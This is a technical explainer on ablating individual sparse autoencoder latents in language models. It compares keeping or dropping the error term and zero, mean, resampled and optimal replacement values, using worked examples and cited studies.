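# Ablating Individual Sparse Autoencoder Latents and Measuring the Effect on the Model

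## Sparse dictionary latents and the idea of removing one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites an internal vector of the language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The units that supply these directions are called latents, or features in many papers. A latent often activates on something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script. Researchers can check whether the language model itself uses that concept by ablating the latent. While the model runs, they replace the latent's activation with a value that does not depend on the current input, most simply zero, and compare the model's output with its output when nothing is changed.

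### The language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, then keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking a linear projection of the residual stream as its input and adding its output back in. Attention layers, whose several heads carry information from one position to another, alternate with MLP layers, whose units are the network's neurons. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

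The layers affect one another only through this sum. A change to the vector at a middle layer reaches the output partly by staying in the sum and partly through the later layers, which now compute on a different input and sometimes offset part of the effect. What a layer adds remains in the residual stream until another layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into next-token probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(l_i) divided by the sum of exp(l_k) over all tokens k, where l_i is token i's logit. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The cross-entropy loss for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability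 the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it is measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

### The autoencoder

Let h be the residual stream at one layer and one token. The encoder computes a vector a = W_enc(h − b) + b_enc, with one number for each latent, where W_enc is a learned matrix and b and b_enc are learned offsets. An activation rule then sets most of these numbers to zero. ReLU zeroes the negative ones, so z_j = max(0, a_j). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers and zeroes the rest, fixing how many latents are active on every token. JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a positive threshold. Under any of these rules, the resulting value z_j is the activation of latent j on that token.

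The decoder holds one fixed vector for each latent, its decoder direction d_j. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds everything up, together with the offset b, to give the reconstruction. The reconstruction never matches h exactly, and the difference is the error term e. So, by definition,

h = Σ_j z_j d_j + b + e.

Latent j contributes the product z_j d_j to the vector. Doubling all of a latent's activations and halving its decoder direction would leave this product unchanged, so the size of an activation is meaningful only relative to the length of d_j. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiply each activation by this length before reporting it. The error term can be sizeable. It accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the original vectors in the autoencoders that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained on the small model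 Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Editing the latents does not change the error term, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes, so an experimenter has to decide whether to keep it in the run.

To train the autoencoder, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect the vectors h, and adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared distance between h and its reconstruction. With ReLU, they add a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. TopK needs no penalty because it directly limits how many latents are active.

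This objective does not depend on what the language model does with h afterwards. A latent can improve the objective even if it describes something left over in the residual stream from an earlier computation, or a regularity of the text that no later layer responds to. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards Monosemanticity* that latents "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone". Ablation is a fair test for the same reason. Since the autoencoder is not trained on downstream effects, finding sensible ones afterwards is independent evidence that the latent has something to do with how the model works.

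The worry has some experimental support. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a comparison by Heap and colleagues between autoencoders for trained language models and autoencoders for models with randomised weights. In several settings the two kinds got similar aggregate interpretability scores, although a model with random weights has learned nothing. Even a perfect geometric match with the true features would not remove the worry. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 audit of sparse autoencoder features, reports a TopK autoencoder whose decoder directions matched the true features with a precision of 1.00 in toy models, where those features are known in advance. The audit still treats this as a correlation. A decoder direction can be correct while the encoder fails to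 fire when the feature is present.

### Three questions about a latent

In papers and casual discussion, people often conflate three questions about a latent: what makes it fire, what someone could read from it, and what changes when someone removes it.

Researchers look at a latent's inputs to find out what makes it fire. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to represent Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeded 5. These figures are good evidence of what the latent detects, but they don't show how the latent affects what the model does next.

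Researchers test what information can be read from a latent by fitting a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the latent's activation. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitting a one-variable logistic classifier to every latent and keeping the best one for each task. A successful probe shows that someone with labeled examples can extract the information from the activation, but it does not show whether any later layer does so.

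Of the three, only removal concerns how the model uses the latent. The researcher picks an output measure m and runs the model on an input x twice, once normally and once with the latent ablated. The ablation effect is m after the ablation minus m before it, with everything else unchanged. Marks and colleagues give the example of the input "The teacher", where m is the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". Ablating a latent that matters for getting the verb right should change this difference.

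*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a small example of how a value inside a network can predict the output without affecting it. The network stores the same number in two places and computes its output from the second copy only. A probe on the first copy predicts the output perfectly, but changing that copy has no effect on the output.

Something like this happens in real networks too. Templeton and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated every active latent, one at a time, measuring the effect on "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which is roughly the chain of facts one needs. Few people would have found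 them by looking for strong activations. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California latent the 97th, and just three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. (Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the latents with large effects were less revealing.)

Probes are also an unreliable guide to what a model uses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could decode the task variables from the network's internal states, but ablating the directions the probes relied on changed its behaviour only a little. Removing sparse autoencoder latents from the same states did more harm on both puzzles, but removing a random set did about as much harm as removing the highest-ranked set.

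Guo and colleagues used probes to try to predict the effects of ablating single latents in four pairs of language model and autoencoder. Among ablations with a nonzero effect, the predicted direction of the change was right in only 17–35% of cases, worse than a coin toss. This was partly because the probe covered only the final token of the prompt, where many of the latents never fire, and the scoring counted a prediction of no change as a miss. But an experimenter who looked only at the final token would have made the same mistake about those latents and had no reason to suspect it.

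### Where the test came from

Researchers were ablating parts of neural networks well before they had sparse autoencoders. Networks are unusually convenient for such experiments because, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes, researchers can record every neuron, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Researchers applied the same idea to larger parts of language models, tracing some abilities to particular attention heads and some factual recall to particular MLP layers.

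Individual neurons rarely have a single meaning. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues use a toy example to suggest why training produces such neurons. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally likely situations, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Training would therefore favor the neuron that fires in two situations. Silencing that neuron would disturb the predictions in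 both, so it would be hard to attribute the change to either one.

Sparse autoencoders offered smaller and cleaner units. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published some of the first dictionaries for language models, mainly for the residual streams of two Pythia models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They studied individual latents by looking at the inputs that activated them, tracing the earlier latents that caused them to activate, and ablating them. One latent activated on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the logit for "s" more than any other, which fits the use of an apostrophe before "s" in "let's" and in possessives, though about 12,000 other logits also fell at least slightly.

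Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a one-layer transformer, extracting dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents from its 512 neurons. They ablated the Arabic-script latent by encoding the layer's activity, setting that latent's activation to zero across the whole text, and running the rest of the model. The model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. In one example it got better at predicting a full stop, and the only tokens the latent had been making less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. A one-layer model is an easy case, however, because its logits depend almost linearly on the latents and no later layers complicate the effect.

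These methods developed quickly in 2024. Marks and colleagues used latents from every layer of Pythia-70M to explain how the model matches verbs to subjects. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of its performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, of which only 7% were dead. They also made ablation part of a general quality score for autoencoders, removing latents one by one from GPT-2 small and recording how the logits changed.

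### One ablation from prompt to prediction

Guo and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-9B with "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Without intervention, the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. If "Turkish" is the correct next token, the loss is 1.05 nats.

They then took latent 99439 in an autoencoder for one layer of the residual stream. At every token position except the first, they computed the latent's activation z_j and subtracted z_j d_j from the residual stream, which changed nothing where the latent was inactive. They left the other latents' activations and the error term unchanged. The later layers ran on the edited vectors and produced new logits. The probability of the correct answer, "Turkish", rose to 0.403 and the loss fell by about 0.14 nats to 0.91, so the latent had been reducing the probability of the correct answer on this prompt.

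Guo and colleagues chose this prompt after they had seen their overall results, so it is not evidence of how common such cases are. They had found latent 99439 with a statistical method that ranks latents by how their activations vary with the model's answers. It ranked 23rd of the 39 latents that the method selected for the task. They also ablated the top-ranked latent, 102779. Ablating it changed the residual stream four times as much as ablating 99439 did, measured by the length of the subtracted vectors, but barely changed the probability of "Turkish".

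## How a latent is removed, with and without the error term

Guo and colleagues removed latent 99439 by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream. Many researchers instead set the latent's activation to zero inside the autoencoder and let the decoder rebuild the whole vector. The two methods give identical results if the researcher adds the error term back to the rebuilt vector. Without it, the rest of the model runs on a different vector, which can change the measured effect.

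### The procedure

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, wanted to know whether latents in one layer of GPT-2 small cause latents in the next layer to fire. To remove latent j, they did roughly the following:

1. Run the model on a batch of text. At the chosen layer, encode and decode the vector h to get its reconstruction, ĥ, and store the error term e = h − ĥ. Store the output measure too.
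2. Run the model on the same text again up to the same layer, and encode h.
3. Set z_j to zero and leave every other activation alone.
4. Decode the changed set of activations.
5. Add the stored error term.
6. Put the result in place of h, run on, and take the output measure again.

They measured the activation of a latent in the next layer as the output. They added the error back so that the autoencoder's inaccuracy at one layer would not disturb the latents at the next. The two runs are identical before the chosen layer, so recomputing the error during the second run would give the same value as the stored error.

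To leave out the error term, a researcher skips step 5. In SAELens, a software library documented by Decode Research, a single line of code ablates a latent by setting its activation to zero at every position of every text in the batch. A separate setting adds the error term, and when it is off, the model runs on the reconstruction alone.

### What the edit amounts to

With the error kept, the vector that goes on to the later layers is the sum of every term in the decomposition of h except one:

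Σ_{i≠j} z_i d_i + b + e = h − z_j d_j.

The equality is exact, apart from rounding, however poor the dictionary is, because the retained error term e contains everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The decoding step is therefore optional. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) skip it and subtract the contributions of their chosen latents directly from the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this requires only one encoder row and one decoder direction per latent. With TopK, the researcher still has to compute all the encoder's outputs to find the k largest.

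*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses the same shortcut in an image model, multiplying one latent's activation z_j by a factor γ. It adds only the resulting change, (γ − 1) z_j d_j, to the original vectors, because decoding the edited activations would mix the intended change with reconstruction errors. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary ablation.

Without the error, the vector is ĥ − z_j d_j. The researcher has subtracted exactly the same thing, but from the reconstruction. Let u = z_j d_j, and let F be everything the model computes from this layer to the output measure. The ablation effect is

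- F(h − u) − F(h) with the error kept, and
- F(ĥ − u) − F(ĥ) without it.

The two effects can differ because F contains attention, activation functions and normalisation, which make it nonlinear. They would always be equal if F were linear apart from a constant. To second order, the effect with the error kept minus the effect without it is approximately −eᵀKu, where K is the matrix of second derivatives of F at h. The gap therefore grows with the size of the error e and of the latent's contribution u, and it disappears if F has no curvature linking them.

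The encoder is not part of F and, as Guo and colleagues point out, matters only through the edit. Once the researcher has computed z_j, it is a fixed number, so the jump in JumpReLU doesn't affect how smoothly the later layers respond.

Each edit is a latent's activation z times a fixed vector d, so researchers can also compare the edits of two latents without running the later layers. On one token, the squared distance between the contributions of latents j and k is z_j²‖d_j‖² + z_k²‖d_k‖² − 2 z_j z_k (d_j·d_k). This holds even if the two latents come from different autoencoders. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches latents between autoencoders trained with different random seeds and computes each pair's error at the layer from sums of such products.

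### A worked example

Suppose that h = (3, 2) and that two latents are active. Their decoder directions are d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), their activations are z_1 = 1.5 and z_2 = 2, and the offset b is zero. The reconstruction is

1.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 1.6),

which leaves an error of (0.3, 0.4). Let the rest of the model be ReLU(x + y − 3), where x and y are the two entries of the vector. The original model's output is ReLU(3 + 2 − 3) = 2.

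Latent 2 contributes (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from h gives (1.8, 0.4), whose entries sum to less than 3, so the output falls to 0. The ablation effect with the error kept is −2.

Without the error term, we start from the reconstruction, which gives an output of 2.7 + 1.6 − 3 = 1.3. Removing latent 2 leaves (1.5, 0), and the output is again 0, so the effect is −1.3.

Comparing the ablated reconstruction with the original model gives a change of −2, from 2 to 0. Replacing h with the reconstruction causes 0.7 of this drop, before latent 2 is ablated. That 0.7 is the splice cost, measured here on the toy output instead of the loss.

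The same calculation for latent 1, and for any latent that isn't firing, gives the following effects:

| Latent removed | Error kept, compared with original model | Error left out, compared with intact reconstruction | Error left out, compared with original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | −1.5 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Latent 2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| A silent latent | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |

The last column is clearly wrong because it assigns an effect to a latent that contributed nothing. It matches the correct figure for latent 2 only because the ReLU outputs zero in both ablated runs. The other two columns are both legitimate, but latent 2 matters more than latent 1 in only one of them.

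The two methods also differ in how much of d_2 they remove. In this example, the error (0.3, 0.4) is exactly half of d_2, so h contains 2.5 units of d_2, although the latent's activation is only 2. Removing the latent but keeping the error leaves the other half unit in the vector, while removing both leaves none. ReLU autoencoders are prone to such errors because their sparsity penalty shrinks the activations. An ablation that keeps the error may therefore remove a concept only partly, even if the latent represents the concept correctly.

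### Choosing the baseline

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablate single latents in Gemma-2-2B, starting from the reconstruction. As a baseline, they run the intact reconstruction through the later layers, so the two runs differ only in whether the latent is present. They explain that if they used the original model as the baseline, the difference would also include the reconstruction error.

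This is a good argument against the last column of the table above, but not against keeping the error, because the two runs also differ only in latent j when the error is kept. In another experiment in the same paper, Hoang and colleagues kept the error. They took prompts that the model had answered correctly, removed small sets of latents, and counted how many answers were still correct. With the error in place, accuracy is 100% when no latents are removed. Without it, the reconstruction alone might have produced some wrong answers.

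The mismatch can be large compared with the effects under study. Tiwari and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between their reconstructions and the original vectors. A reconstruction with that similarity must differ from the original by at least 46% of the original's length. The set of latents they were most interested in accounted for only 5.7% of the length. They avoided the mismatch by keeping the error term and comparing with the original model. If they had dropped the error term and kept the same baseline, dropping it would have changed the vector far more than ablating the latents.

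Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measure a latent's importance without adding back the error term. They set the latent to zero in the reconstruction and record how much the cross-entropy loss rises compared with a run using the intact reconstruction, and they report splice cost separately. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they trained one autoencoder in the usual way and a second on vectors with a single dominant direction removed, which they restored after decoding. On the same text, the first autoencoder's reconstruction gave a loss 0.043 nats higher than the second's, so their splice costs differed by the same amount. Removing one of the 50 latents with the largest effects in the second autoencoder raised the loss by 0.010 nats on average. If someone measured these effects against the original model instead, switching autoencoders could easily change the result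 more than removing an important latent.

Ablating a latent while keeping the error term measures how the output would change if the latent's contribution were missing from the model's usual residual stream. It is the natural choice for explaining a particular answer. Leaving the error out measures how much the output depends on the latent when the model has only the reconstruction to work with. That suits someone who is evaluating an autoencoder or wants to be sure that nothing in the error can stand in for the latent. However, every later layer then works on an input it would not normally receive, so the latent may matter more or less than in the original model. How much this matters depends on how much the error contributes to the output.

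Most of the studies discussed so far keep the error term. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) also keeps it when ablating latents in Gemma-2-2B while the model names the first letter of a word.

| Study | Vector after the ablation | Baseline | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | h minus the latent's contribution | Original model | Log-probability of the correct answer |
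| Balcells and colleagues | h minus the latent's contribution | Original model | Activations of latents in the next layer |
| Chanin and colleagues | h minus the latent's contribution | Original model | Logit of the correct letter minus the mean logit of the others |
| Tiwari and colleagues | h minus the contributions of a set | Original model | Share of True/False answers that flip |
| Hoang and colleagues, sets of latents | h minus the contributions of a set | Original model | Share of answers still correct |
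| Hoang and colleagues, single latents | ĥ minus the latent's contribution | Intact reconstruction | Change in all the logits |
| Delisle and Tan | ĥ minus the latent's contribution | Intact reconstruction | Cross-entropy loss |

The signs of effects also need checking when comparing numbers between papers. Chanin and colleagues describe an effect as negative when the ablation lowers the output measure, but their pseudocode subtracts the new value from the baseline, which gives the opposite sign.

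### One position or all of them

A latent has a separate activation at every token position, so the researcher also has to decide at which positions to remove it. In a language model, attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so an edit at one position can change predictions only at that position and later ones.

Removing a latent at every position tests all the uses the model makes of it on that text. Guo and colleagues remove it at every position except the first. Removing it at a single position is a narrower test, and the result depends on choosing a sensible position. In a prompt ending with, say, "dog has the first letter:", Chanin and colleagues ablated latents at "dog", several tokens before the model has to produce the letter. If they had ablated only at the final token, later attention layers could still have retrieved the information from the word's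 position.

Marks and colleagues treat each latent at each position as a separate part of the model. For prompts that follow a template, where the third word, for example, always plays the same role, they keep the positions separate and average the effects over prompts. For ordinary text, they sum the effects over positions before averaging over prompts. This sum may not equal the effect of removing the latent at every position at once, because later layers respond nonlinearly to combined edits.

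To avoid side effects in regions where the latent is weak, the image study edits only the patches of an image where the latent is most active. It selects the smallest group that holds at least 80% of the latent's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. An ablation done this way may leave up to a fifth of that activation in place.

Many language models produce enormous values at the first position, known as massive activations, and later positions attend heavily to that token. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance of the residual stream in both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2. When they left out the first position, the share fell to 3% in Llama and 4% in GPT-2. In Llama, the latents that mainly rebuild this direction fire almost exclusively at the first position. An ablation that includes the first position in such a model may disturb a vector that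 every later token depends on, for reasons that have little to do with the text.

Leaving out the first position doesn't always help. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding the first slot of the array lowered it only from 77% to 67%, while also excluding the tokenizer's special tokens lowered it to 15%. Code that skips only index zero may therefore leave in positions it was meant to exclude.

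### Running the encoder again

All the procedures in the table of studies encode the original vector once, change the result, and don't encode the edited vector again at that layer. This keeps the other latents' activations fixed, whereas encoding the edited vector again would change some of them.

Let w_i be the encoder's row for latent i, and a_i the number that the encoder computes for it before the activation rule. After an ablation of latent j with the error kept, that number becomes

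a_i − z_j (w_i·d_j).

Under ReLU, an inactive latent i can start firing only if w_i·d_j is negative, meaning that latent j had been lowering its pre-activation. This can happen more easily under TopK, because latent j drops out of the top k and the next-highest latent can replace it even if that latent's own pre-activation hasn't changed.

In the toy example, one encoder that produces the activations above computes a_1 = x − 0.75y and a_2 = 1.25y − 0.5. If we add a third latent with a_3 = (0.8x − 0.6y)/3 and TopK keeps the two largest values, then h = (3, 2) gives 1.5, 2 and 0.4, so latents 1 and 2 fire. Removing latent 2 with the error kept changes the vector to (1.8, 0.4), which gives 1.5, 0 and 0.4. Latent 3 now fires, although its value did not change. Decoding these new activations would remove one latent and insert another.

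The same thing can happen without a second encoding if the researcher zeroes the latent's value before applying TopK. The SAELens example avoids this by editing the activations after the activation function has been applied.

Re-encoding the edited vector can still show whether the removal was complete. For a latent under ReLU, the formula with i = j gives z_j (1 − w_j·d_j), so the latent remains active whenever w_j·d_j is below 1. This check is harder to interpret without the error term, because encoding a reconstruction changes the activations even without an ablation. In the example, encoding the intact reconstruction (2.7, 1.6) gives latent 2 an activation of 1.5 instead of 2.

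### Dictionaries at later layers

To follow an effect through the model, researchers also need autoencoders at later layers. Balcells and colleagues use the next layer's autoencoder only to record activations, so it doesn't affect the run. Marks and colleagues treat the latents and error terms of many layers as parts of the model's computation, with autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream.

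If later reconstructions replace the model's own vectors, the result depends on how the researcher handles the later error terms. Suppose an ablation at an early layer changes the vector at a later layer from g to g′, and let R(g) be the later autoencoder's reconstruction of g. If the researcher recomputes the error for the changed vector, the model receives R(g′) + g′ − R(g′), which equals g′, so the later autoencoder has no effect on the output.

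If the researcher holds the later error at its original value instead, the model receives R(g′) + g − R(g). The ablation can then affect the rest of the run only by changing the later reconstruction, so any part of its effect that the later dictionary fails to capture is lost at that layer. If the researcher leaves the later error out, the model receives R(g′), and the matching baseline is R(g). The change at the later layer is R(g′) − R(g) in both cases, but it is added to g when the error is held and to R(g) when it is left out.

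## What the removed activation is replaced by: zero, mean or resampled values

Most of the ablations described so far set a latent's activation to zero, but a researcher can put other numbers in its place. Call the replacement value r. With the error term kept, the later layers receive

h + (r − z_j) d_j.

The choice of r therefore only affects how far the vector moves along the latent's decoder direction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats every replacement as a dose, based on a similar observation.

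### The replacement rules

Researchers mostly use three rules:

- Zero ablation sets r = 0. It measures how the output would change if the latent contributed nothing.
- Mean ablation sets r = E[z_j], the latent's average activation over some body of text. It measures how much the output depends on the latent departing from its usual level.
- Resample ablation sets r = z_j(x′), the latent's activation on another input x′ drawn at random. It measures how much the output depends on the activation coming from this input and not some other one. The result varies with the draw, so researchers usually average over several.

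Suppose a latent fires on 2% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 on those tokens. Its mean over all tokens is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. The table gives the edit r − z_j on a token where the activation is 6 and on one where it is 0.

| Replacement | r | Edit where the activation is 6 | Edit where the latent is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.1 | −5.9 | +0.1 |
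| Mean over tokens where the latent fires | 5 | −1 | +5 |
| Draw from all tokens | 0 in 98% of draws | −6 in 98% of draws | 0 in 98% of draws, otherwise about +5 |
| Draw from nonzero values only, leaving silent tokens alone | 4, for example | −2 | 0 |

On the active token, zero and mean ablation make almost the same edit. They differ on the other 98% of tokens, where zero ablation changes nothing and mean ablation adds 0.1. In a text of 10,000 tokens, mean ablation removes a total of 980 units of activation from the 200 active tokens and adds 980 units across the 9,800 inactive ones. If the output responded to the latent with the same slope everywhere, these changes would cancel, and the average effect of mean ablation over the text would be exactly zero, however steep the slope. Averaging the absolute effects prevents this cancellation.

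Mean ablation's edits to tokens where the latent is inactive also matter when a study focuses on one position. Guo and colleagues examined 756 latent-task pairs. In 213 of them, the latent had a noticeable estimated effect on the answer but never fired at the final token of the prompt. Zeroing such a latent does not change the vector at that token, whereas mean ablation does.

Setting a latent to its mean over active tokens is rarely sensible at every position, because this would turn the latent on throughout the text. A researcher could use this mean only where the latent already fires, but this would test how much the exact strength of firing matters.

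Resampling has the same complication. Drawing replacement values from all tokens turns the latent off on about 196 of the 200 active tokens in the example, but also turns it on at about 196 of the 9,800 inactive ones. Half of the large edits therefore insert the concept instead of removing it, and the measured effect combines the harm from losing the latent with the harm from adding it where it was inactive.

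Delisle and Tan compared this rule with two that leave zeros unchanged. One replaces each positive activation with another positive activation of the same latent. The other does the same but takes the new value only from similar positions, such as tokens 8 to 15, because a latent may fire more strongly at some positions than at others. They used 16 draws per latent and took the values from articles they didn't use to measure the effects. The choice of rule can change which latents rank as most important.

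Strictly speaking, the two rules that leave zeros unchanged are not ablations, because the current input still determines whether the latent fires. If a latent had the value 5 whenever it fired, replacing that value with a draw from its nonzero values would change nothing, even if the model relied heavily on the latent.

### Means over a task

Mean ablation results are hard to interpret without knowing which text the mean comes from. Delisle and Tan average over general encyclopedia articles. Guo and colleagues compute a separate mean for each task from prompts they don't use for testing.

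The difference can be large. Suppose the latent in the example represents Python code and every prompt in a task is Python, so it fires at about 5 throughout. Zero ablation gives an edit of −5, and replacing the activation with the general mean gives an edit of −4.9. Replacing it with the task mean, which is 5, gives an edit of roughly zero, so the latent appears to have no effect.

People who study circuits usually want task-mean ablation. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for some behaviour of the model, and the aim is to explain why the model answers one prompt differently from another. With zero ablation, a circuit for a Python task would have to include every latent that keeps the model writing Python or producing sensible text. Task-mean ablation holds these latents at their average activation over the task's prompts, so the circuit doesn't have to include them.

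Marks and colleagues use it in this way to test their circuits for matching verbs to subjects. They replace every latent and error term outside the circuit with its mean at the same position in the task's prompts, and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the average output measure for the full model, m(C) is the average when only the circuit C keeps its own values, and m(∅) is the average when everything is set to its mean value. If these are 3, 2.5 and 0.5, the faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5), or 0.8. With everything at its mean, the model still has information about the task but none about the particular prompt. A high score therefore means that the circuit explains most of what the model does beyond what it would do with mean values alone. The score doesn't show how the model identifies the task, and a latent that is essential on every prompt can be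 missing from the circuit.

Using a separate mean for each position can also leak information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that if only one prompt in a dataset reaches a certain length, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own value, so the ablation removes nothing there. They avoid this by using one pooled mean for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onward.

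To find the latents that belong in a circuit, Marks and colleagues replace each latent's activation with its value on a matched prompt, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher". Replacing a latent that responds equally to both prompts has no effect, so the remaining effects concern singular and plural. This method can also reveal latents that zero ablation misses. A latent for plural nouns may be inactive on "The teacher", so zeroing it does nothing, but patching in its value from "The teachers" activates it and may change the verb the model predicts.

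The replacement value here depends on the current input, because the input determines which prompt it is paired with, so this too falls outside the strict definition of ablation. Li and Janson call it a partial ablation and note that the new value may still carry useful information about the original prompt. The method also requires pairs of prompts that line up token by token, which are hard to construct for most behaviours. When Marks and colleagues have only single inputs, they replace the activation with zero instead.

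### When zero and mean ablation disagree

An independent researcher nearly published a finding that depended on the replacement value. The experiment used a TopK autoencoder with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on the second occurrence of a repeated word, and the researcher wanted to know which attention head in that layer made it fire. Each of the 2,000 test prompts contained the tokens A B and, after a gap, A again, so B was the natural continuation.

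Setting head 3's output to zero cut the latent's activation by 57%, but replacing it with its mean over the same prompts raised the activation by 7%. The zero-ablation result had suggested a simple circuit in which head 3 drove the latent, since zeroing head 6, the most important head for the task overall, cut the activation by only 12%. Under mean ablation, no head changed the activation by more than about 14%.

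In this experiment the researcher ablated a head and used the latent only to measure the effect. The result therefore suggests that the choice of replacement value can matter when ablating heads, but it doesn't show that zeroing and mean-ablating a latent would disagree as much. It also covers only one layer. The disagreement recurred with autoencoders trained from three random seeds, but the percentages come from one of them. The two methods did agree on a second latent, which lost about 30% of its activation under both when the researcher ablated head 6.

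The researcher's explanation is that the head never outputs exactly zero in normal use, so the rest of the model reacts unpredictably to a zero. But the latent might instead depend on something head 3 contributes to all the test prompts. Every prompt contained a repetition, so the mean still includes any such shared contribution. Replacing the head's output with its mean over ordinary text would help distinguish the two explanations.

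### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information that the later layers would have used. Spoofing gives those layers misleading information, because the replacement value suits a different input or contradicts the rest of the vector.

They illustrate this with a model that must tell two inputs apart using only one component. Without that component's information, a model that responded sensibly would give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Only the 0.69 nats reflects how much the component's information helps the model.

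To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm on average:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x; a), M(x))].

M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component set to a, and L is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. a* has no formula, so the search for it starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent.

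No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than a*, the constant that minimizes expected loss. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the constants it draws from, so it cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. Zero and the mean are also constants. Any loss they cause beyond that of a* must come from spoofing, since a* gives the model no more information about the input than they do.

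Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. Most of the loss under zero ablation would therefore have been avoided with a better constant. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to replacement with activations from matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

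The best constant is still specific to the task. Like a task mean, it can supply whatever the component contributes on every prompt, so a small effect doesn't show that the component is unnecessary.

### Whether zero means "off"

These results are a strong argument against zeroing attention heads. Li and Janson explain that zero would be a neutral value if the model had been trained with dropout, which randomly sets components to zero so that later layers learn to work without them. Otherwise, the later layers are not trained to treat zero as missing information.

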